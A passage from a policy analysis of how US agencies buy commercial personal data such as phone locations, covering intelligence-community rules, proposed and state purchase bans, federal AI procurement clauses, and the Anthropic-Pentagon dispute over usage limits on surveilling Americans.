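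The exclusions leave more room for argument. The policy exempts public records, published works and "similar documents or databases", including subscription ones. Products that investigators use to look people up often combine public records with commercial data, and an agency could stress the public records to claim the exemption. The policy also exempts limited samples that a seller provides for evaluation, but it counts a free trial as a purchase, so the agency must decide which it has been offered. Data for research and development is exempt if the agency tells ODNI beforehand, an ethics board or similar body oversees the work, and nobody uses the data for anything else. If a company volunteers data that it never sells, the first condition may not be met, because there may be no transaction that "normally would involve a fee".

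### Approval, safeguards and exceptions

Once the agency has classed its feed as sensitive, it must write an analysis before buying. It must identify its legal authority and the mission the data would serve, and assess the risks to privacy and security. It must also make a reasonable effort to find out where the data came from, and consider whether filtered or anonymized data would be enough. It must then judge whether the value of the data "likely outweighs" the risks it cannot reasonably reduce. It can rely on another agency's risk assessments of the same data.

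The head of the agency approves the purchase but can delegate that power in writing to anyone of "the appropriate level of seniority". Privacy and civil liberties officials take part in the decision "to the extent appropriate given operational security considerations". They cannot veto the purchase, and neither ODNI nor a court has to approve it.

The policy lists possible safeguards for the data after purchase:

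- limits on how many people can see it;
- audits of searches, and standards for the reason an analyst must have before searching;
- written justification and a senior leader's approval for searches meant to return information on a known US person;
- senior approval for data mining, in which software looks for patterns without starting from a particular suspect;
- restrictions on passing on results about Americans;
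- masking, which tells an analyst that information about an American exists but hides it until someone approves its release;
- deletion of irrelevant results about Americans;
- additional protective measures or training.

Several of these safeguards are strong. The rule on searches for known Americans comes close to an internal warrant procedure, although the person who approves the search works for the agency that wants it. But when an agency decides it needs enhanced safeguards, the policy requires only "one or more measures, such as" those on the list. Read literally, the policy lets an agency comply just by giving its analysts extra training. The agency's head approves the choice of safeguards and can delegate that approval too.

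In "exigent circumstances" an agency can buy first and do the analysis afterwards. It must record its reasons and complete the skipped steps "promptly". The policy does not define exigency or set a deadline in days, and nobody outside the agency has to confirm that the situation was urgent. The exception suspends the approval procedure, but the Constitution, statutes and the attorney general's guidelines for each agency still apply.

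Much of the policy assumes that each agency obtains data directly from a seller. Under its definitions, an agency does not "collect" information that another intelligence agency lawfully provides. The receiving agency must still safeguard the data, though not in the same way as the first. However, it can argue that it does not have to go through the approval procedure. This matters more as sharing becomes easier. The Intercept (2025) reported that ODNI planned a single portal through which spy agencies could use commercial data, including sensitive data. One purchase could then serve many agencies, and the assessment would come at the time of purchase, when the data's eventual uses are hardest to foresee.

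### How the Space Force filled in the blanks

The intelligence branch of the US Space Force has published unusually detailed rules for applying the policy. U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) replaces the choice between sensitive and not sensitive with a scale. Each class carries the safeguards of the classes below it, plus its own. For location data about Americans, the scale works as follows:

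| Class | Location data about Americans | Main safeguards added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not sensitive | US locations filtered out | Access limited by organization; search audits; privacy and legal review every three years |
| Moderately sensitive | Accurate only to more than 1,000 meters | Limits on searches; filtering where appropriate; annual review |
| Highly sensitive | Accurate to less than 1,000 meters, but not persistent | Access limited to named people; review before anyone shares results |
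| Extremely sensitive | Precise and persistent | An officer or civilian manager approves searches in advance |

Under this scale, two hours of precise location data, the amount at issue in *Chatrie*, would probably be highly rather than extremely sensitive, and an analyst could search it without advance approval. Medical, biometric and financial records about Americans always count as extremely sensitive. A dataset is classified by its most sensitive feature, so a broker's product that is mostly harmless but includes some medical data gets the strictest treatment.

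The Space Force also narrowed the gap for shared data by requiring units to get approval before using a dataset that someone else has already bought. For sensitive data, a lieutenant colonel or a civilian of similar grade can give that approval. In urgent cases, a general or a designated colonel must sign the memo explaining why a unit skipped the steps. Waiver requests go to the Space Force intelligence office that manages the policy and prepares the reports on it.

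Units should also check whether a vendor has "substantiated violations" of US privacy law or restrictions on its operations. According to a note, bad press does not count against the vendor. These checks should turn up records like the FTC's order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel over location data, although a company that settled could say that its alleged violations were never substantiated.

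However, the memorandum suggests that agencies may be slow to comply. The original deadline was August 2024, but the Space Force did not issue these rules, its first under the policy, until May 7, 2026. Units then got nine more months to adopt procedures and a year to assess data they had already bought, unless an oversight official accepts the data without a new assessment. The memorandum twice mentions a shortage of the privacy and civil liberties officers who are supposed to review each sensitive purchase before it happens and annually after that.

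The Space Force's rules apply only to its intelligence work. The Defense Department is still preparing guidance for its other staff. The department now has commercial language models that, according to Just Security, could be used to surveil Americans.

### The first public figures

ODNI's policy requires annual reports to Congress and a public report every two years. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information*, the government declassified the first public report on September 15, 2026. That was 28 months after the original framework but less than two years after the memorandum that replaced it, so it is unclear whether the report was late.

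According to Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, the report gives statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, some of what they spend, and some of the uses. This is progress from 2022, when the agencies could not give their own director a full list of the data they bought. But every category Sherman mentions describes purchases that went ahead. To tell whether the test restrains anyone, readers would also need to know how many purchases the agencies rejected or cut back, how often they invoked exigent circumstances, and how many datasets they classed as not sensitive. The totals also depend on how each agency classifies its data, since one that sets a high bar for "substantial" will report fewer sensitive purchases.

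Sherman's main complaint is that the report widened the gap between intelligence agencies and the rest of the government. Federal law enforcement agencies also buy personal data from brokers, but the policy does not require them to publish anything comparable.

### Homeland Security's location data

Immigration and border agencies are outside the intelligence community, so ODNI's policy does not apply to them, but they have their own privacy rules. For many kinds of systems, federal law requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it starts using the system. The assessment publicly explains what personal data the system collects and why.

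In September 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported, in OIG-23-61, that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service, all part of the department, had bought phone location data without following the department's privacy policy. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, describes a CBP trial called the "AdID Efficacy Pilot", which ran from 2019 to 2021 and obtained such data directly from a broker and through two commercial platforms. The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment. ICE refused at the time, saying that the data produced leads it might otherwise miss.

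Written rules helped in this case because the inspector general could compare the purchases with an existing requirement. But little followed from the finding that agencies had broken the law, and ICE bought access to phone location data again in 2025, through Webloc.

The rules for buying Thomson Reuters CLEAR depend on which agency is buying it. The company advertises CLEAR as an investigative platform with billions of data points on people and businesses. The advisers' report listed a purchase by Homeland Security's intelligence office, which used CLEAR to "resolve identities" and find leads for further analysis. ICE has also had a CLEAR contract, and critics have long pressed Thomson Reuters to stop working for the department because they believe the platform helps with detention and deportation.

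Homeland Security's intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community, so it has to decide whether CLEAR is sensitive and, if it is, write the analysis and report the purchase to ODNI. ICE can buy the same product for deportation cases without doing any of this, even though its searches may have more immediate consequences for the people it finds. This gives officials an incentive to move searches from the intelligence office to ICE to avoid the policy, although no public record shows that they have done so.

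### What the FBI has said it buys

The FBI is partly inside the intelligence community, so ODNI's policy covers its intelligence work. When a purchase serves both intelligence and law enforcement, the policy applies "to the maximum extent practicable".

Public statements about the FBI's data purchases are hard to reconcile. In 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, testified that the FBI had bought location data derived from internet advertising for a national security pilot project, but that it no longer did so and now used a court-authorized process. In 2025 staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported that the FBI "does not purchase real time continuous location information". In March 2026 Wray's successor, Kash Patel, confirmed to Congress that the bureau buys commercially available information.

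These statements don't strictly contradict one another. Wray spoke only about one kind of data at one time, and the board's staff ruled out only data that is both continuous and in real time. Records of a person's movements last month fall outside the staff's statement, yet they are enough to establish a pattern of life. Patel's confirmation covers a category that ranges from address histories to location trails. Together, the three statements don't establish whether the FBI buys records of where Americans' phones have been.

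The board's report described several commercial services that FBI employees search directly, and the limits on their use, but Interface notes that it had no information on Clearview AI, ZeroFox or Babel Street. ZeroFox, which the FBI hired to send alerts about social media posts, had reportedly labeled several Black Lives Matter protesters "threat actors" under an earlier contract with another client.

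### Local police and Fog Data Science

Local police can subscribe to similar location data. Fog Data Science sells Fog Reveal, a tool that searches phone locations that come from advertising data. Baumohl wrote in 2023 that companies typically sell such tools only to government agencies, and that the known users of Fog Reveal were state and local police.

Surveillance ordinances are the rules most likely to bring such a subscription before elected officials. Oakland's definition of surveillance technology is broad enough to cover Fog Reveal, so police there would need a council vote to subscribe. Berkeley's definition is narrower, and Fog could argue that it doesn't cover Fog Reveal because the apps collected the data.

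None of the refusals, delays and lawsuits in Oakland, San Francisco, Berkeley and San Diego described earlier concerned a subscription to phone location data. Most involved equipment that people could see or hear about, such as cameras, drones and gunshot detectors. Police in those cities may never have wanted location data, or they may have bought it without recognizing it as surveillance technology or got it from a neighboring agency. A location subscription is easy to overlook because detectives use it by logging in on a computer, and the invoice looks like any other software bill.

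Most American police departments work in places without such an ordinance. In those places, who reviews a purchase often depends on its price, as it did in Kalamazoo until September 2026. A restriction on the seller, like the FTC's order against Gravy Analytics, applies wherever the buyer is.

### European intelligence agencies

European agencies buy the same kinds of data, sometimes from the same companies. Interface describes research by the investigative outlet VSquare and the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, which found that at least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc since 2022. Austria's interior ministry bought Tangles, the software that Webloc plugs into, and has declined to say whether the ministry can use the location feature.

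Interface surveyed people who oversee intelligence agencies in eleven democracies. Only one delegation said it hears about new contracts when the agencies sign them, and none could delay or block a contract. Most could not report publicly on how much commercial data the agencies use. Most had the power to inspect how agencies pass such data to partners at home or abroad, but none had done so. The overseers were describing their own powers, and they have some interest in asking for more but little reason to understate what they can do.

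Some of these bodies have still gone further than their American counterparts by saying publicly that a purchase lacked a legal basis. Norway's oversight committee concluded that the country's intelligence service was buying metadata unlawfully. The defense ministry responded by applying its procedure for openly available information, which resembles the approach ODNI's advisers had rejected as outdated. The Dutch oversight body found shortcomings in 2018 and again in 2024. In 2024 it reported that the services had acquired datasets with tens of millions of entries, mostly from the internal systems of companies and institutions. The Dutch government announced improvements the following March.

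Judging by these cases, the United States has a more detailed public procedure for buying this data than Europe seems to have. Overseers in Norway and the Netherlands, however, were willing to publish a finding against an intelligence service. Neither approach stopped the purchases, as the American policy lets agencies approve their own requests and the Norwegian and Dutch findings came after the agencies had the data.

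### What the data is for, and what nobody outside can check

The agencies say that commercial data often has "critical intelligence value" and that foreign adversaries buy it too. Known contracts include social media alerts for the FBI, a database of corporate and other commercial records for the Navy, and a tool for the Coast Guard to collect and translate open sources. The advisers, who had access to classified examples, agreed that the data is clearly valuable. Their report is better evidence than the agencies' own statements, though the agencies supplied the sample the advisers reviewed.

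The data's value for foreign intelligence doesn't show how often analysts look up people in the United States or why, which is what most Americans would ask. The policy requires agencies to record the purpose of each purchase, the source and volume of the data, and the safeguards. But it makes audits of searches optional, and the required annual reports cover datasets rather than individual searches. An agency could therefore truthfully report buying one location feed for counterterrorism, and the report would be the same whether analysts had searched it for ten Americans or ten thousand.

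ODNI tells intelligence agencies to consider whether a vendor could see or reuse their search terms, and the Space Force wants contracts to bar vendors from sharing or selling them. These precautions are sensible, since a foreign spy could learn from a list of searches whom an agency is interested in. But they also prevent residents and reporters from using search logs to find misuse, as they did with license plate readers. People who appear in an intelligence agency's purchased data can't request the logs themselves, so an inspector general or a congressional committee has to do it for them.

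## Laws that forbid agencies to buy data

ODNI's policy lets agencies decide for themselves whether to buy data, and police and immigration agencies don't have to follow it. A law against buying data would remove that choice for all of them. It could also let judges enforce the ban by excluding unlawfully bought data from court. Congress has considered several such bills without enacting one, and Montana passed its own law in 2025.

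### What the federal bill covers

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. Congress' *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, which the House passed on April 17, 2024, by 219 votes to 199. Tech Policy Press' *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* explains that the Stored Communications Act already limits what phone and internet companies can disclose to the government. The bill would add to that law a ban on law enforcement and intelligence agencies obtaining covered records from third parties "in exchange for anything of value", which includes subscription and access fees.

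The bill covers the contents of communications, the customer records of phone and internet companies, and location information derived from a radio signal, such as a phone's. It applies only to data that came from one of those companies, from someone's online account or from their device. It also covers anonymized data that could be linked to a person by combining it with other information, as nearly every location feed could be. The bill protects everyone inside the United States and Americans abroad.

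Brokers also sell many other kinds of records. CBP bought domestic flight records, including passengers' names, full itineraries and financial details, from a broker that major airlines own, according to EPIC's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*. *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* (Eddington, Cato Institute, 2026) cites reporting that ICE searches a huge database of insurance claims and medical bills. Both agencies could probably keep buying these records, because they are not messages, phone or internet customer records, or locations derived from a radio signal.

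The ban covers purchases from any private company, no matter how many others handled the data first. CBP could not avoid it by buying records from Venntel that Gravy Analytics had collected. The ban applies to federal, state and local law enforcement and to the intelligence community. A city's transport department could still buy location data to study traffic, but it could not give that data to the police.

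The bill exempts four kinds of information:

- what a person has voluntarily made public on social media;
- public government records and "widely distributed media";
- data for a background check, if the person consents in writing and the agency destroys the data afterwards;
- data from license plate readers, public or private.

The exception for plate readers is the largest, since the bill would not restrict Flock's network, and enough plate records can reveal a driver's routine. The social media exception matters most for protests. EPIC notes that police bought location data from social media platforms to track protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, and in Baltimore. If the data came from posts the protesters had made public, the bill would let police buy such data again.

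### What happens to data an agency buys anyway

The bill would bar courts, grand juries and agency hearings from admitting unlawfully bought records or any evidence derived from them. If an unlawfully bought location trail led detectives to a house where they found a gun, prosecutors could not use the gun as evidence. Courts can now admit some unlawfully obtained evidence if officers acted in good faith, and that exception will probably preserve the evidence against Okello Chatrie. The bill has no such exception. The ban would also apply in deportation hearings, where the constitutional rule against unlawfully obtained evidence usually does not.

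Excluding evidence has no effect if an agency never offers any in court. An analyst can use purchased data to decide whom to watch without a judge hearing about it. The bill requires the attorney general to write procedures that minimize how much data agencies keep and prohibit them from passing it on, but it does not expressly require them to delete it. It also adds no fine. The Stored Communications Act already lets people sue over some knowing violations, but they would first have to find out about the purchase.

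Agencies could still compel a broker to hand over the same records, but they would need a court order under the standard that applies to phone and internet companies. After *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, they would generally need a warrant to get someone's location history.

Under a further rule, intelligence agencies could acquire the location, web browsing and search histories of people in the United States for foreign intelligence only through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that puts much national security surveillance under a special court.

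### Section 702 and the failed attempts to pass a ban

Supporters of a ban on data purchases have repeatedly tried to attach it to the renewal of Section 702 of FISA. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a warrant, including their messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can then search. Congress has to renew this power every few years, which gives supporters of a ban a deadline to use as leverage. Data purchases have no such deadline because agencies don't need permission from Congress to buy data.

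Senator Rand Paul offered the House's bill as an amendment to the 2024 extension of Section 702. The Senate defeated the amendment and never took up the bill separately, as Eddington recounts. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* is the bill's arrival in the Senate on April 18, 2024.

The main successor is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Senators Ron Wyden, Mike Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis introduced on March 12. It would renew Section 702 for four years and, with some exceptions, require a warrant before officials read Americans' communications. According to a summary from the office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a House sponsor, it would also ban federal purchases of Americans' data from brokers without a warrant. However, the ban's section heading mentions only federal law enforcement, and a separate section deals with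 intelligence agencies. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* names two other bills on the same problem, the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. Any of these bills that Congress has not enacted will expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027.

In April 2026, Representative Warren Davidson, who had sponsored the 2024 bill, offered a narrower version as an *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026), a House bill to extend Section 702. The amendment would bar purchases only by federal law enforcement and protect only "United States persons", mostly citizens and permanent residents. ICE could not buy a bulk location feed, because it would include Americans' phones, but could still pay to look up a person it knew had no permanent status.

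Davidson's amendment also leaves a way around the ban. Like the 2024 bill, it forbids agencies outside law enforcement and intelligence to pass purchased data to the police. That was enough in the 2024 bill because no police force could buy the data. Under the amendment, a county sheriff could buy a data feed and give it to ICE.

House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to extend the FISA spy authority without amendments, arguing that adding any "jeopardizes its passage", The Daily Signal reported. On April 16, a senator urged colleagues to close the data broker loophole now, telling them, "You are not going to get another chance this year" (Congressional Record, 2026). Early the next morning, House Republicans who opposed their leaders' plans blocked a five-year extension and an 18-month one, and the House passed a short-term extension to April 30, according to Washington Examiner's *House passes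 short term extension of FISA spy authority* (2026).

On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension, with support from 42 Democrats (Corbett, 2026, *42 House Democrats Join GOP in Passing Warrantless Mass Surveillance Bill*). Davidson supported it and told colleagues to "bank this win" and then start on the rest of the "surveillance state", according to Fox News' *Congress passes short-term FISA 702 extension*. He was apparently willing to let the purchase ban wait. But Congress could agree only on a further delay to June 12.

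The law then lapsed. In early June, seven Republicans and almost every Democrat blocked a three-year extension in the Senate. Wyden offered a nine-month extension in exchange for warrant requirements, but Senator John Cornyn objected, according to Demand Progress' *Senate Surveillance Hawks Shoot Down Deal to Renew FISA* (2026). On June 11 the House rejected a short-term extension, 198 to 218. Privacy rules had divided Congress for months, but the immediate cause of the lapse was a dispute over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) attributes the Democrats' unity largely to that choice.

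Section 702 has lapsed, but collection under it continues because the surveillance court had already approved the program until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The lapse does not affect agencies' data purchases, which never relied on Section 702. In November, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were pressing for renewal before the new Congress begins. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to put the renewal in the annual defense bill. Wyden opposes renewing the law without major reforms and told Sledge he has never felt so close to winning them.

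In a 2023 YouGov poll that POGO cites, 80% of Americans agreed that agencies should get a warrant before they buy location information, internet records and other sensitive data. But agencies will remain as free to buy data as before if the surveillance law lapses or is renewed without mentioning purchases.

### Montana's ban

Montana became the first state to close the data broker loophole, according to the EFF. State senator Daniel Emrich introduced the bill in February 2025, and it took effect on October 1 of that year, according to palabra's *A New Data Privacy Law In Montana Aims to Protect Everyone*.

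Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 282* (2025), a "governmental entity may not purchase" nine kinds of data unless a court has issued a search warrant or investigative subpoena. The list includes electronic communications, phone customers' records, bank transfer information, precise location and data from tracking devices. It also includes "sensitive data", which covers religion, health, citizenship status and biometric data such as face scans. Pseudonymous data, which has no name on it but could be linked to a person using additional information, is on the list too, so a sheriff cannot defend a purchase by pointing out that the records contain only advertising IDs.

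Montana's law is broader than the federal bill. It covers health records from any source and applies to every state and local agency, not just the police. It has no exception for plate readers, but it is unclear about whether plate records are among the kinds of data it lists.

The law's ban uses a narrower verb, "purchase", so it does not prevent a broker from giving data away, and the law has no rule against accepting data that another agency bought. A separate provision requires agencies to get a warrant, with exceptions, before they "obtain the stored data of an electronic device". A defendant could argue that this covers a broker's copy of a phone's location records, but the text does not settle this.

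Courts and agencies in Montana cannot admit evidence that officials obtained by breaking the ban, and police cannot use it in an affidavit for a search warrant. Without the affidavit rule, police could buy data to find a suspect and then cite it to get a warrant for the suspect's phone.

Montana's SB 282 sets no fine and does not require agencies to report their purchases or submit to audits. The state also has nothing like the annual report that exposed San Francisco's face searches. A breach would therefore come to light mainly when a defense lawyer asked how police had found a client, or when a reporter asked for the invoices.

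### Maryland's limit on sellers

The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act restricts the companies that sell data. It took effect in October 2025 and applies to companies' handling of personal data starting in April 2026. Most state privacy laws let a company sell sensitive data if the person consents, but Maryland's forbids the sale even then. Its definition of sensitive data includes precise location, health, religion and immigration status. The ban applies to sales to any buyer, including ICE and advertisers.

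In August 2026 privacy advocates accused data brokers of violating Maryland's privacy law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies, and called on the state to investigate (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*). The accusation is unproven, and brokers may answer that the law, like most state privacy laws, lets companies cooperate with the police. That defense is plausible when a company reports a crime it has noticed, but weak when it sells officers a subscription to search data about everyone.

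The state attorney general enforces Maryland's law, which gives residents no right to sue. Its limit on sellers therefore depends on one office being willing to investigate companies that are often based elsewhere. Those companies' government customers, which may include Maryland's own police, seldom publicize what they buy. The FTC's order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel had a similar weakness.

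### A month of phones around a protest

Suppose a large protest takes place outside a courthouse, and a broker offers the location records of every phone that came within half a mile of the courthouse that month. The records are accurate to about 20 meters and labeled only with advertising IDs. A buyer could use them to work out which people came to several rallies, where they sleep, and whether they visit a mosque or a union hall.

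| Law | City police | ICE | What the law leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law today | Can buy | Can buy | Everything |
| House bill of 2024 | Cannot buy | Cannot buy | Plate reader records from nearby streets; protesters' public posts |
| Davidson's 2026 amendment | Can buy | Cannot buy | City police can give the records to ICE |
| Montana, for a protest in Helena | Cannot buy | Can buy | ICE can share what it learns at no charge |
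| Maryland, for a protest in Baltimore | Broker cannot sell | Broker cannot sell | Police can use records that a broker sold illegally; phones of people from other states |

If someone at the protest set fire to a police car, detectives could still get location data under the House bill by asking a judge for a warrant covering phones near the car at the time of the fire. The judge would have little basis for approving a month of records on everyone nearby, since most of those people are not suspects. The House bill and Montana's law therefore let the police investigate the fire but stop them from compiling a list of protesters.

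The plate reader exception weakens that protection considerably. A month of records from cameras around the courthouse would identify many of the people who drove to the rallies, because registration records connect a plate to its owner. Protesters who came by train would be safer. Police might also be able to infer some of the banned information from data they can still buy.

Maryland's law is the only one in the table that both stops a local police force from getting the records and limits ICE without a change in federal law. It does so by binding a private company, which avoids the constitutional problem of a state telling federal officers how to do their work. But it protects only Maryland residents and does not keep the records out of court.

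### Lost leads and foreign buyers

Officials argue that they would lose leads under a ban. ICE gave this reason when it rejected its inspector general's recommendation to stop using phone location data. POGO replies that officers could still use location data to catch suspects if they followed the Fourth Amendment to get it. EPIC adds that the Internal Revenue Service bought location data on millions of phones to look for criminal suspects and found none.

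The IRS case is only one failure, and the data may work better for agencies that already know whom they are looking for. The House bill's order procedure is a better answer, because detectives investigating a known crime could still get data from the broker. They could no longer search before they had a crime or a suspect. Some of those searches must produce real leads, but such searches would also put every protester in a database.

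Two drafting problems strengthen the officials' case. First, the bill has no emergency exception for purchases. If a child goes missing, police may accept a broker's data for free or ask a judge for an order, but they may not pay to search a feed that evening. Congress could easily fix this, since the *Government Surveillance Reform Act* already has such an exception for reading Section 702 data. Officials who use it must explain why to the surveillance court and Congress within 14 days.

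The second problem is harder to fix. Intelligence agencies buy data feeds from phones in foreign ports and cities, and some of those phones belong to Americans. ODNI's policy allows a small share, but the House bill protects Americans abroad and sets no minimum, so an agency that bought a feed of a million phones would break the law if a few hundred belonged to Americans. An advertising ID does not reveal its owner's nationality, so the agency would have to rely on the broker to filter out American phones, which brokers can do only imperfectly. A threshold would solve this but bring back the vague wording that makes ODNI's test easy to satisfy.

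The other main argument against the bill is that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy data that American agencies could not. The Biden White House opposed the bill partly for this reason when the House voted on it in 2024. The argument is accurate, since the bill does not restrict sales to anyone else. The Justice Department's export rules close part of that gap, though a foreign service could try to buy through a front company.

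The argument is a better reason to restrict sellers than to let the police keep buying. A foreign government's access to Americans' location records is no less dangerous when the FBI has them too. If enforced, a national law like Maryland's would stop both from buying the records, and police could still use warrants to get any that companies continued to hold. Such a law would probably be harder to pass than a ban on government purchases because it would disrupt a much larger commercial market.

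## Limits on use in federal AI contracts

Laws against buying data do little about the data that agencies already hold. An agency with a month of phone locations still has to analyze them, and it may rent a language model from a private company to do so. A use restriction in the rental contract could forbid the agency from using the model to profile Americans, even when it acquired the data lawfully.

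The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, instructs civilian agencies on what their AI contracts should contain. The purchasing agency writes its own terms or uses a standard clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing. Congress can set limits by statute, and a seller can refuse to license its model for certain purposes. In 2026 Anthropic held to such a refusal, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

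### The budget office's two memos

OMB's memos apply to ICE and CBP, which ODNI's policy on purchased data does not cover. In autumn 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued M-24-18, a memo on buying AI responsibly. For products that identify people by face, fingerprint or gait, OMB urged agencies to address the risk that a vendor had used data collected unlawfully or without proper consent. It also encouraged them to ask for evidence that the product matched people accurately. An agency that followed this advice would have questioned Clearview AI closely about the pictures it copied, but could still have weighed the risk and bought the product.

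The memo applied to new solicitations from late March 2025. On April 3 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-22, so the biometric guidance could only have affected very few contracts.

M-25-22 is mostly about competition and value for money. Agencies must avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, favor American AI, and stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. The memo drops the earlier separate guidance on biometrics. Contracts for "high-impact" AI must let the agency carry out the safeguards in a companion memo, M-25-21, which include testing, an impact assessment and human oversight. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including face identification in public places, but an agency can decide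 that a particular system is not.

A model that sorts purchased location data and gives an officer a list of people to look into might not meet that definition, because the agency could say that the officer makes the decision and the list is only a lead. Both procurement memos also exempt national security systems. They regulate how agencies buy and manage AI but don't forbid any particular analysis of purchased data.

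### GSA's clause, from any lawful purpose to the contract's scope

In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable license to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the seller, including limits on use.

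Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's "discretionary policies". However, the draft would not have required a company to retrain its model or change its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. It might therefore have allowed refusals that the company had trained into the model, but it would have barred filters that blocked prompts under company policy.

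The draft's definition of "Government" included every entity entitled to buy through GSA. State and local governments can buy information technology that way, so a police department ordering through GSA might have received the same license. The parties to an individual order could change the license by agreement, so a seller could have obtained a ban on profiling Americans only if the agency accepted it.

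Industry objected to much of the draft, and GSA published a revision in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions:

| Subject | March draft | June revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government's license | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Products covered | AI capabilities generally | Language models that process government data |
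| Exemptions | None stated | Models inside common commercial products, or incidental to what the agency is buying |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Agencies' contractors must maximize use of American-controlled models |
| Companies behind the seller | Seller answers for them | Separate terms for the model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider |

GSA issued the clause around October 1 as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, which lets contracting officers use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19 with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Its language could still change during the formal rulemaking, although the law firm Wiley titled its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.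 Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

The June text improves on the March draft by limiting the license to the contract's scope. If the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) buys a model to translate documents, an ICE analyst who uses it to search phone records for protesters exceeds the license. But the agency writes the scope. An order for "analysis of commercially available information in support of investigations" would permit the same search, and an order giving all staff general AI access might permit it too. The contracting officer is unlikely to object, since the agency is enforcing the limit against itself.

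The exemption for incidental AI is also a gap. The vendor of a location-data platform may add a language model that answers questions about the data. The vendor could then argue that the agency is buying the data and that the model is incidental, a term the June revision did not define.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The main public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive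 cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The department did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the two sides began negotiating a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every department contract for AI services.

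Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

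Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. The same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here."

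### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged the exclusion in two courts on March 9. One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case went on. The government appealed (Anthropic, 2026). On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing the government's views on AI, and that it had not given the company a hearing first. She also found that the designation exceeded § 3252, a law Congress wrote to address sabotage by adversaries. The department's whole rationale was in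 a four-page memo by Michael, and government lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Lin's ruling did not require the department to accept the limits or to buy from Anthropic. She wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor and to end its contracts lawfully.

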